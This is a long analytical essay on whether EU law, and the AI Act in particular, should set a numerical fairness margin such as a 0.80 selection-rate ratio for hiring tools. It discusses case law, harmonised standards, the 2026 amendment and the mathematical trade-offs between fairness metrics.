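### Justification and proportionality

In an indirect discrimination case, the defendant can justify a rule even if it causes a very large disparity. The court examines the justification in steps. The rule must serve a legitimate aim, and it must be appropriate, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. It must also be necessary, so it fails if a less harmful measure would achieve the aim. Finally, the disadvantage it causes must not be out of proportion to the aim.

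CHEZ illustrates each step. The European Court of Justice accepted preventing fraud, protecting people from electrocution and other injuries, and keeping the supply reliable as legitimate aims. The company still had to prove that tampering had taken place and that a serious risk remained some 25 years later, and could not just call this common knowledge. Putting meters out of reach seemed an appropriate way to stop tampering. It was less clearly necessary, because Bulgaria's equality body reported that other electricity companies had brought their meters back down and used different techniques. Even if nothing else worked as well, the national court had to weigh the insult to a whole district, most of whose residents had done nothing wrong, and the residents' interest in reading their own meters. The Court thought the practice would probably fail this last step, but left the decision to the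 Bulgarian court.

None of the steps depends directly on the size of the gap. Suppose two providers sell hiring tools. The first tool has a ratio of 0.70, entirely because the job requires an engineering qualification that fewer women hold, and its provider has looked for an alternative without finding one. The second has a ratio of 0.88 because it marks applicants down for career breaks, which have no bearing on the job, and a version without that criterion would predict performance equally well. If both gaps amount to a particular disadvantage, the first tool could be lawful and the second unlawful, yet a margin of 0.80 would reject the first and allow the second. The size of the gap still matters in the final weighing, since a larger disadvantage needs a better reason.

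In Seymour-Smith, three of the five Lords found a slight but consistent tendency for men to stay in their jobs longer, Personnel Today reported in *Sex-bias ruling not cut and dry, warn lawyers* (2000). The House of Lords nevertheless upheld the two-year rule, because the government was entitled to think that it would encourage recruitment. Governments have more room to justify such rules than companies, which have to show that a rule meets a real business need. The European Court of Justice had allowed member states broad discretion in social policy, but insisted that "mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment were not enough.

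Nobody knows how strict courts will be with software. Weerts and colleagues expect defendants to argue that a tool that disadvantages women is justified because it predicts good employees accurately. This defence is circular if the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. The tool may also be less accurate on real applicants than it was in testing. A judge could reject the defence, but a claimant would need access to the data and the training process to expose its flaws. Weerts and colleagues cite one scholar's prediction that indirect discrimination by machine learning will pass the proportionality test in most scenarios. If that is right, judging each disparity in context could protect applicants less than a crude numerical margin would.

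### Standard statistics without a pass mark

Wachter and colleagues want judges to stop relying on intuition. It is obvious that a height requirement excludes women, but a tool might reject applicants because of a combination of browsing habits and word choice that nobody would guess was linked to sex or ethnicity. They therefore expect statistics to become the normal evidence in cases about automated decisions, and propose a common measure, conditional demographic disparity. It measures how much outcomes still differ between groups after comparing people who are alike on a chosen factor, such as education.

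Supporters of judging each disparity in context want the measure to describe the size of the gap without setting a threshold for it. One reason is that the acceptable size depends on the system's purpose, the harm it can do and the number of people it affects. They also prefer a description to a test of statistical significance, because with millions of applicants even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The significance test that the Commission proposed in Seymour-Smith would have this problem today.

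A shared measure would also help with what an Advocate General called the "battle of numbers", in which the side that can afford better statisticians has the advantage. But the parties could still argue about which factor to compare people on. An employer that compares only applicants with equal years of unbroken employment may find no gap between men and women, even though the dispute is about whether unbroken employment should count. Wachter and colleagues also concede that, unless regulators intervene, only the organisations that run the systems will have the data and expertise to produce the figures.

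Supporters of a margin and those who would judge each case in context agree that the judge should see a number. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues, who favour judging in context, use the same measure in their experiments. The two sides disagree over whether a ratio of 0.75 should oblige the judge to presume discrimination or only give the judge a reason to consider it.

### Delay, access and predictability

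An obvious objection is that judgment in context comes too late. Seymour-Smith and Perez lost their jobs in 1991, and the House of Lords did not decide their case until 2000. According to the European Court of Justice, the High Court had found that the statistics did not prove a disproportionate effect on women, while the Court of Appeal had found indirect discrimination. Experienced judges applying the same rule disagreed about whether a gap of about 8.5 points was large. The European Court of Justice's ruling did not help much. In *European Court of Justice Decision in Seymour-Smith*, the law firm Thompsons complained that the Court had provided "very little guidance".

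Wachter and colleagues note that people across the EU seldom use the existing complaint procedures. A harmful system can survive for years, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. The tax authority's risk model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, and the authority wrongly accused parents of fraud over a decade. Weerts and colleagues describe how parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. It took years of investigation to establish the full scale of the scandal.

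Both groups of researchers more or less grant the developers' complaint. Weerts and colleagues say that a developer who asks what value a metric must have will usually be told some version of "it depends". Wachter and colleagues go further and warn that flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity", which leaves room for fairness hacking.

Their answer is an "early warning system". Organisations would build their systems to produce the standard statistics regularly, so that developers, regulators and courts could notice a disparity before anyone sued. This would deal with much of the problem of discovery. A numerical margin would need the same data, and without regular measurement it would not have helped the Dutch parents.

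Providers could also work through much of the legal test themselves. They can write down the purpose of each criterion, check that the criterion predicts something the job requires, and train alternative models to see whether any narrows the gap without making the tool worse. A provider that had done this would know more about its own product and be in a far better position in court than one that had merely reached 0.80.

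Under the contextual approach, a provider still would not know when to stop reducing a disparity. If the best available model has a ratio of 0.82, and another would reach 0.90 with slightly lower accuracy, the provider knows what to weigh but not how a judge will weigh it. The early warning system has a similar gap, because Wachter and colleagues do not suggest how large a disparity must be to trigger a warning. A threshold that only triggered a closer look would be compatible with everything they say about judges, because it would not determine legality. Without one, each provider would have to choose its own.

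## The case for leaving numbers to providers and standards bodies

Under the Act as adopted, providers choose their own thresholds. The European Parliament and the Council widened the duties to detect and reduce bias, required some deployers to write their own assessments, and relied on European standards bodies for the technical detail. Any numerical margin would come from a provider, a deployer or a technical standard.

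### How the fairness duties changed between 2021 and 2024

In the proposal, only a recital connected Article 9, on risk management, to fundamental rights. The adopted article itself covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Non-discrimination is one of those rights, and discrimination is a foreseeable risk of hiring software. A provider that tests a hiring tool only for accuracy can therefore no longer argue that Article 9 has nothing to do with discrimination, and would have to explain how it overlooked that risk.

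Much of Article 9 still depends on judgment. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". As in 2021, the article does not specify who makes that judgment. A new paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider whose gap comes entirely from a required qualification could argue that no redesign would close the gap, so Article 9 does not require it to try.

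Article 10, on data, became stricter in one respect and more lenient in two others. Providers must now take measures against biases they find in their data, as well as look for them. But the proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete", whereas the Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", and a breach no longer carries the Act's highest fines. The article still covers data, not results, so a provider could rebalance its training data, document this, and still end up with a model whose selection-rate ratio is 0.75.

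The largest addition is the fundamental rights impact assessment, though many deployers do not have to write one. *Article 27* of the AI Act requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems used to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A public hospital that buys a tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs must therefore write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool to screen applicants for cashier jobs does not have to.

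Before first use, the deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm those people risk, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. None of this requires a threshold. A careful deployer could include one anyway, and Roy, Papadopoulos and colleagues want deployers to set their tolerances in this document. Most private employers, however, will not produce one.

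Codes of conduct, now in Article 95, remain voluntary. The article keeps the proposal's idea that such codes should rest on "clear objectives and key performance indicators", and adds gender equality and the protection of vulnerable people as possible subjects. An association of recruitment firms could write a minimum ratio of 0.85 into a code and measure its members against it. Members that followed the code would not be presumed to comply with the Act, and a firm that disliked the figure could decline to sign.

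### Harmonised standards and common specifications

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and electrotechnical matters, are supposed to supply most of the technical detail. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. The European Commission requests a standard, a joint committee called JTC 21 drafts it, and the national members comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

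Providers don't have to follow a standard, but those that don't must work out for themselves what the Act requires and convince the authorities that they got it right. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, calls harmonised standards the Commission's "preferred default". If a standard contained a minimum ratio, most providers would probably treat that ratio as the law.

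In May 2023, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including data quality, risk management and accuracy. For data, it wanted "procedures for detecting and addressing biases", including the potential for proxy discrimination, in which a system disadvantages a group through something that correlates with membership, such as a postcode. A standard could satisfy that wording without limiting the gap that remains between groups.

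Under Article 41, the Commission may write the technical rules itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Following these rules, called common specifications, creates the same presumption of compliance as following the standards. A provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could therefore try to introduce a minimum selection-rate ratio for hiring tools without amending the Act. A provider whose tool fell below the ratio would have to justify its approach, a duty close to the one a statutory margin could impose.

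The Commission can use this power only if it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time. An implementing measure also must not settle essential political questions that belong to the legislature, and opponents would surely argue that the tolerable gap between men and women is one of them. The 2026 amendment left Article 41 unchanged.

### The argument for flexible limits

The uses that the Act lists as high-risk differ so much that the same number would mean different things in each. One of them is ranking emergency calls. Suppose 40% of callers over 70 have a real emergency, compared with 20% of younger callers. A system that made no mistakes would send ambulances to exactly those callers. The ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's would be 0.50, so the system would fail a minimum of 0.80.

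A system that missed 10% of the older callers' emergencies and 2% of the younger callers' would be worse but score slightly better. It would send 360 and 196 ambulances, raising its ratio to 0.54. A sensible limit for this use would apply to the share of real emergencies that the system misses in each group. The system's provider is likely to know that, but a legislator covering hiring, credit and emergency calls might not, or would have to write a separate rule for each.

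Providers can also test what their own product can achieve. A provider of a hiring tool can train ten versions and see at what ratio its predictions become less accurate. If that happens only above 0.93, the duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible is a good reason to aim for 0.93. A number that applies to every product has to be low enough for the ones that struggle most to meet it, unless the legislator is willing to ban them.

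Davis and Schmidt (2025) set out the advantages of leaving the detail to standards bodies in *Standardised bias?*, although they criticise how the EU has done so. Legislators can keep the law general and technology-neutral, while specialists fill in the detail and update it faster than a parliament could. Standards bodies can also cooperate with international counterparts, which helps companies that sell in several markets. The presumption of compliance gives providers legal certainty without forcing them all to use the same method.

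This is how the EU already regulates many products. A law on product safety can require that a cot not trap a child's head, and a standard can then state how far apart the bars may be. If research shows that the distance is wrong, the standards committee revises the standard without changing the law. The comparison with fairness has an obvious weakness, because people disagree about whether a ratio of 0.82 is an injury, while nobody disputes that a trapped head is. A committee can't determine how much inequality is acceptable by measurement, the way it can work out a safe distance between bars by measuring small children's heads.

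The claim that standards bodies are faster also has little support so far. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first standard in the Official Journal. By comparison, the Commission proposed its amendment of the Act in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council had adopted it by July 2026. That amendment mostly changed dates and procedures, which are easier to agree on than bias. Still, if the legislature can amend the Act in eight months, it could presumably correct a badly chosen ratio.

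Providers have an interest in choosing a lenient threshold, so the argument also depends on someone checking their choices. Mittelstadt considers self-assessment weaker oversight than assessment by an outside body, and thinks this makes it more important that equality bodies use their right to see a provider's documentation. Since the 2026 amendment, equality bodies have to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, though they keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the authority to organise tests. An equality body could thus discover that a provider had chosen a more lenient threshold than its competitors.

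### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Providers were supposed to have these standards well before the high-risk rules applied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. Legislators responded by postponing the rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The recitals cite the late standards as a reason for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

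The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the Parliament's position on the amendment to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's research service gives a different adoption date, 29 May.

The delay may have effects that last beyond the new start date. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, this also covers later units of the same model, as long as the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before that date. A provider that sells a hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged tool to others without meeting the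 new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's tool with a ratio of 0.60 could stay outside the Act's requirements for years, although equality law would still apply to it. A numerical margin would have the same gap if it followed the same transitional rule.

The amendment did not add a fairness figure. Its main change on bias is a new Article 4a, which lets deployers as well as providers process sensitive data to detect bias. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies and lets more of them use simplified quality management.

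### The Commission's guidelines and the impact assessment template

The Commission must also publish guidelines, and it could in principle suggest a figure in them. The first set, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only helps companies determine whether a system is high-risk. The draft leaves the requirements themselves to later guidance and states that the guidelines are not binding. It appeared on 19 May, some three months after the original deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reported that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

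A provider who wants to know whether 0.80 is acceptable must wait for the later guidelines, on Articles 8 to 15. Those could at least give examples of suitable metrics and thresholds for particular uses. They would not bind a court, but a provider who ignored them would need a good explanation.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, writes the template questionnaire for the impact assessment. The amendment requires this questionnaire to make compliance simpler. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a commercial document written after the amendment's adoption, describes the official questionnaire as still in development. If a deployer has already covered a point in a data protection impact assessment, the deployer may now refer to the relevant section or copy it. Under the 2024 wording, the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection one.

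This could matter for discrimination, because the two assessments have different purposes. A data protection assessment might explain why the employer needs applicants' dates of birth and how it will store them, without comparing selection rates for older and younger people. A deployer who copies it would learn nothing more about fairness. The AI Office could prevent this by asking deployers what differences they measured between groups and how large a gap they would tolerate, but Article 27 does not require it to do so.

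FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have written an unofficial guide. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, they want deployers to treat the assessment as part of governance, not as a formality.

### Standards on quality and risk management

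One harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, was available by late October 2026. It describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to ensure that its products meet the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July as the first in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that a Commission decision published in the Official Journal made it applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

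The draft text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It has clauses on validation, data management, monitoring after the sale and the handling of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people a system may affect, and the bodies that protect their rights, on fundamental rights. The standard applies to every sector, so it is not a natural place for a minimum ratio in hiring. It can help a company make sure that someone tests for bias and that managers see the result, but a company with excellent procedures could still decide that a ratio of 0.75 is good enough.

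The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, should have more influence on that decision, because Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. In October 2025, CEN listed it as a working draft, with an annex on the scope and strength of fundamental rights. A year later, the Parliament's research service listed it as still in development.

Mittelstadt expects providers to define, through their risk management systems, how outcomes should be distributed across groups and to choose the corrections if the actual distribution differs. If he is right, the number will usually appear in the provider's risk file. He warns that this process may be biased. For example, a provider might compare men with women and white with black applicants, but never look at black women separately.

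### The draft standard on managing bias

The document closest to the subject of a fairness margin is prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives November 2024 as the project's start and November 2026 as the date of the draft. EN 18286 took about a year to reach the Official Journal after its draft of October 2025. If prEN 18283 takes as long, it will get there in November 2027, only weeks before the rules for hiring tools start to apply. Any serious disagreement about bias would use up those weeks.

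The standard is broader in scope than Article 10. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias caused by the algorithm's design. A provider with balanced data and a ratio of 0.75 would therefore also have to examine the algorithm's design. DIN's summary describes "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, but mentions no particular metric or limit.

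The summary also states that the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The word "unwanted" has a technical origin. Any system that selects people must prefer some to others, so engineers need a word for the preferences that nobody intended. Mittelstadt gives the example of a tool that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance and so disadvantages people who took parental leave, which the employer did not intend.

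The wording causes trouble when the employer wants the preference. Suppose an employer asks for software that favours unbroken employment, because it believes that career breaks make people less productive, and the tool works as specified. The employer would still have to justify the criterion under equality law, because it disadvantages women. On a narrow reading of the scope, the standard would not cover this bias, because nobody involved considers it unwanted.

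An authority would probably read it differently. The summary describes unwanted bias as included, which leaves room for other kinds, and adds "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 requires providers to deal with bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not they or their customers object to it. If the final standard left out wanted bias, providers who followed it would not be presumed to comply on that point. The drafters could avoid the problem by stating that bias prohibited by law always counts as unwanted.

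They could also require every provider of a hiring tool to calculate the selection-rate ratio without setting a minimum. An authority could then compare products, although each provider would still choose its own limit.

### Whether standards bodies can and should decide

Mittelstadt thinks the standards may specify metrics, documentation, methods of correction, and perhaps how to define the groups that a provider compares, but he considers it unlikely that they will state whether a gap between groups is discriminatory or acceptable. He lists "ambiguity in thresholds" among the open challenges for equality bodies.

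The legislators left the question of a numerical margin to the standards bodies, but Mittelstadt expects the answers to come from providers' risk management and deployers' impact assessments. He bases this partly on how standards bodies have handled contested values before. When they wrote ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility, they looked for agreement that already existed in international law and regulation, which lets a committee avoid deciding moral questions itself. The EU has no such agreement on how large a disparity must be to be unlawful, because the courts have avoided naming a figure.

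Davis and Schmidt doubt that a useful standard on bias is feasible. AI has so many uses, and the meaning of fairness depends so heavily on each, that the committees would have to write a great deal of guidance to help providers in practice. A short general standard would be too vague to help providers, and a detailed one would not suit the variety of systems and values in Europe. The technical specification on bias that CEN and CENELEC have already adopted from the international bodies avoids directly addressing the disputed meaning of bias.

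Their other objection is about legitimacy. If a committee of mostly technical experts decides how much inequality is acceptable, it makes a political choice that nobody elected it to make. It could instead seek consensus among everyone affected, but industry, equality bodies and civil society want different things, and Davis and Schmidt think agreement may be impossible. The objection is stronger for more useful standards. A committee needs no mandate to recommend good record-keeping, but it would need a very strong one to set the ratio at 0.80 for every hiring tool in the EU.

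Defenders of standards can reply that the committees do not have to decide what is unlawful. The presumption of compliance covers only the Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant can still rely on equality law, and a judge can find discrimination even if the provider followed every standard. On this view, the committees describe how to measure a gap and the courts decide whether it is justified, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also want. The reply seems right, but it leaves providers with much less of the promised legal certainty, because they still would not know which ratio is enough.

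Choosing how to measure a gap is also partly political, though it is a smaller choice than setting a minimum. As the two ratios in Seymour-Smith show, a committee that told providers whether to compare success rates or failure rates would influence how serious a gap looks.

Another reply is to broaden participation. Article 40 calls for balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and Equinet takes part in the work of JTC 21. In a revised draft of its request, published in January 2025, the Commission told the standards bodies to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and not to adopt international standards uncritically where those might conflict with the Act. Davis and Schmidt welcome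 the revised draft.

Mittelstadt is not reassured by this kind of participation. Manufacturers play the central role in standards bodies, while civil society groups often attend only as observers and lack the money and staff to follow the work. He describes Equinet as an outlier because it has members across Europe and could fund its participation through an academic project. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards. The demands at issue included publishing the committees' minutes and working documents. ANEC's involvement in a quality management standard is also limited evidence of what would happen if a committee had to agree on a ratio.

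Another problem is that standards bodies usually sell their standards, so an applicant who wanted to know how a provider should have tested a tool might have to pay to find out. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required free access to four harmonised standards on other subjects. Mittelstadt thought it unclear whether the same would apply to standards under the AI Act. Anyone could read a ratio in the Act itself for free.

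The Commission could address the complaint about legitimacy by setting the figure itself under Article 41. It is accountable to the Parliament, and a committee of the member states would vote on the draft. This gives it a stronger mandate than JTC 21, but a weaker one than the Parliament and the Council, which could have set a margin in 2024 or 2026 and did not.

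## Whether a single fairness measure could define the margin

Courts have declined to name a figure because so much depends on context. A legislator or standards committee that wanted to set one would first have to choose what it measures, and that choice can decide whether a hiring tool passes. The selection-rate ratio is the simplest candidate, but Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues cite a survey that counted 91 definitions of fairness for classifiers, the programs that sort people into categories such as "select" and "reject".

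### Comparing applicants with the same education

The selection-rate ratio ignores every difference between applicants except their group. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 male applicants and 260 of the 500 female applicants have degrees. The screening tool selects 40% of graduates and 1 in 15 of the other applicants, with the same rates for men and women.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Rate for both |
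|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 280 of 700 | 104 of 260 | 40% |
| No degree | 20 of 300 | 16 of 240 | 6.7% |
| All applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | – |

The overall ratio is still 0.80. But a woman with a degree has the same chance as a man with one, and the same is true of applicants without degrees. The gap arises entirely because 70% of the men have degrees and only 52% of the women do.

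Conditional demographic disparity, the measure that *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends to courts, takes such differences into account. To calculate it, one counts only people who share a characteristic $R$, such as having a degree, and compares the share of women among those selected with the share of women among those rejected:

$$A_R = \frac{\text{selected women with } R}{\text{all selected applicants with } R} \qquad D_R = \frac{\text{rejected women with } R}{\text{all rejected applicants with } R}$$

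Women with $R$ are at a disadvantage if their share of the rejected applicants with $R$ ($D_R$) is greater than their share of the selected ones ($A_R$). In the example, women make up 27% of both selected and rejected graduates, and 44% of both selected and rejected applicants without degrees. The gap within each education level is therefore zero, although women make up 29% of all selected applicants and 35% of all rejected ones.

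A margin requires a single figure, so someone has to combine the results for the different levels. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use an average that weights each level by its number of applicants. They apply it to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.795, just below 0.80. In the published data for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. The weighted average across departments changes these shares to 42% and 40%, so women did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

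A weighted average can hide gaps, because a gap against women in one department can cancel out a gap against men in another. The choice of factor is a bigger problem for a fixed limit. The parties to a lawsuit can already dispute that choice, but with a fixed limit the law would have to specify which factors count for which jobs. Otherwise a provider could try education, experience and postcode in turn, and report whichever made the gap disappear.

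### Comparing decisions with the right answer

Other measures ask how often the tool is wrong. They assume that each applicant either is or isn't suitable for the job, and that someone can find out which. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defined the two that matter most here, for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Carried over to hiring, equal error rates means that the tool makes both kinds of mistake equally often for men and women:

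$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{unsuitable, man}) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{unsuitable, woman})$$

$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{suitable, man}) = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{suitable, woman})$$

The probability in the upper line is the false positive rate, and the one in the lower line is the miss rate. Equal predictive value starts from the people the tool selected and asks how many of them are suitable:

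$$P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{selected, man}) = P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{selected, woman})$$

Predictive value and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many unsuitable people the tool selects. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain the difference using prisons. Predictive value is like asking what proportion of people in jail are innocent, whereas the false positive rate is like asking what proportion of innocent people are in jail. One proportion could be high while the other is low.

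Both measures are very hard to apply to hiring because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. An employer can't count the suitable people it turned away. It can rate the people it hired, but those ratings may also be biased. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore recommend conditional or unconditional demographic parity for hiring, lending and education, where past decisions were probably prejudiced and there is no agreed right answer. For cancer screening they recommend equal miss rates, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. For police software that might mistake a passer-by for a suspect, they recommend equal false positive rates or equal predictive value, because the harm comes from false positives.

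All of these uses can fall under the Act's high-risk rules. As with emergency calls, this counts against a single fairness measure for the whole Act, but much less against one for hiring tools alone.

### Why the measures conflict

If the law demands exact equality, satisfying several fairness measures at once is mathematically impossible in most cases, so a legislator usually cannot avoid choosing between measures by requiring several.

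The best-known results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that gives defendants in US courts a risk score for reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates and reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, compared predictive value instead. It replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because equal shares of the black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

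Chouldechova showed that both could be right. The quantities are tied together by the base rate $p$, which is the share of a group that really has the property the tool is looking for:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{predictive value}}{\text{predictive value}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

If a tool has the same predictive value and miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with equal predictive values and miss rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

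The same thing happens in hiring. Suppose that half of the 1,000 men are suitable for a job, and 30% of the 500 women. The predictive value is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 for both. The false positive rates are

$$\text{men: } \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 0.20 \qquad\qquad \text{women: } \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 \approx 0.09$$

The tool selects 500 men, of whom 400 are suitable, and 150 women, of whom 120 are suitable. It mistakenly selects 100 of the 500 unsuitable men and 30 of the 350 unsuitable women, so an unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unsuitable woman.

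The selection-rate ratio is 0.60, so the tool would also fail a limit of 0.80 by a wide margin. This is no accident of the numbers. Whenever predictive value and miss rate are the same for both groups, the selection-rate ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, here 0.3 to 0.5. The provider can repair one measure only by damaging another:

| | Selection-rate ratio | Predictive value (men / women) | Miss rate (men / women) | False positive rate (men / women) |
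|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| Selects 40 more women, all unsuitable | 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Selects 200 fewer men, 160 of them suitable | 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.09 |

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the men and 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 are suitable. Suitable men and suitable women must have the same average score, and so must unsuitable men and unsuitable women. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

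The reason takes only a few lines, which Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, set out in a more general form. Let $y$ be the average score of suitable applicants and $x$ that of unsuitable ones, with the same values for men and women. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p_m\, y + (1-p_m)\, x = p_m \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_w\, y + (1-p_w)\, x = p_w$$

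Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(p_m - p_w)(y - x) = p_m - p_w$. If the base rates differ, $y - x$ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every suitable applicant must score 1 and every unsuitable one 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same problem, so a company can't avoid it by replacing software with human recruiters.

Smola and Smola go further and prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion tests for one kind of difference between the groups, and as long as the groups' data differ at all, some other criterion will detect a difference that the list missed. Allowing a tolerance on each criterion doesn't help if the groups differ by enough. This matters less for a legal margin than it may seem, because their standard of fairness requires the two groups' data to be identical,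 and equality law has never required men and women to have the same qualifications or work histories. Some of the criteria that a tool fails will therefore have no legal relevance. The theorem still counts against any claim that being within the margin proves a tool fair.

All of these results take the base rates as given. Base rates are especially doubtful in hiring, because "suitable" often means "rated highly by a past manager". If those managers underrated women, the true base rates may be closer together than 0.5 and 0.3, and the conflict between the measures would be smaller than it looks.

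### Approximate equality

However, a rule that the ratio must be at least 0.80 allows some inequality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that even small tolerances can make it possible to satisfy several fairness measures at once.

They began with miss rates, false positive rates and accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. If each may differ between groups by up to $\gamma$, and the base rates differ by $\epsilon_p$, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the three limits is

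$$\frac{4\gamma}{\epsilon_p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\epsilon_p^2}$$

when the gap in base rates is at least twice the tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, as in the hiring example, the result is 0.75. Three quarters of the combinations are open to the provider, although many of them describe tools too inaccurate for anyone to want.

Predictive value is harder to equalise than accuracy, so solutions for that case were counted by computer, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. Exact equality allowed 3,640 combinations of rates, all with equal base rates. A tolerance of ten percentage points allowed 199,314.

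They then tested 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race, using five real datasets that included Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and US census data. For each pairing, an optimisation program looked for a set of people to select that kept miss rates, false positive rates and predictive values close together without making the selection less precise. It found such a set for at least one selection size in all but three pairings. One of the three was the German examination, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The base rates for commuting times differed slightly more between racial groups, but this caused less trouble because they were nearer to 50%. Bell and colleagues conclude that a tolerance of five points often works when base rates differ by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

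The hiring example is one of the cases where a tool can keep several measures within a margin at once. If the tool selects 442 men instead of 500, of whom 375 are suitable, the predictive values are 0.85 and 0.80, the miss rates 0.25 and 0.20, and the false positive rates 0.13 and 0.09. Every difference is within five points, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.68. Bell and colleagues did not include equal selection rates among their limits, so their results are of little help to a provider that must also reach a ratio of 0.80.

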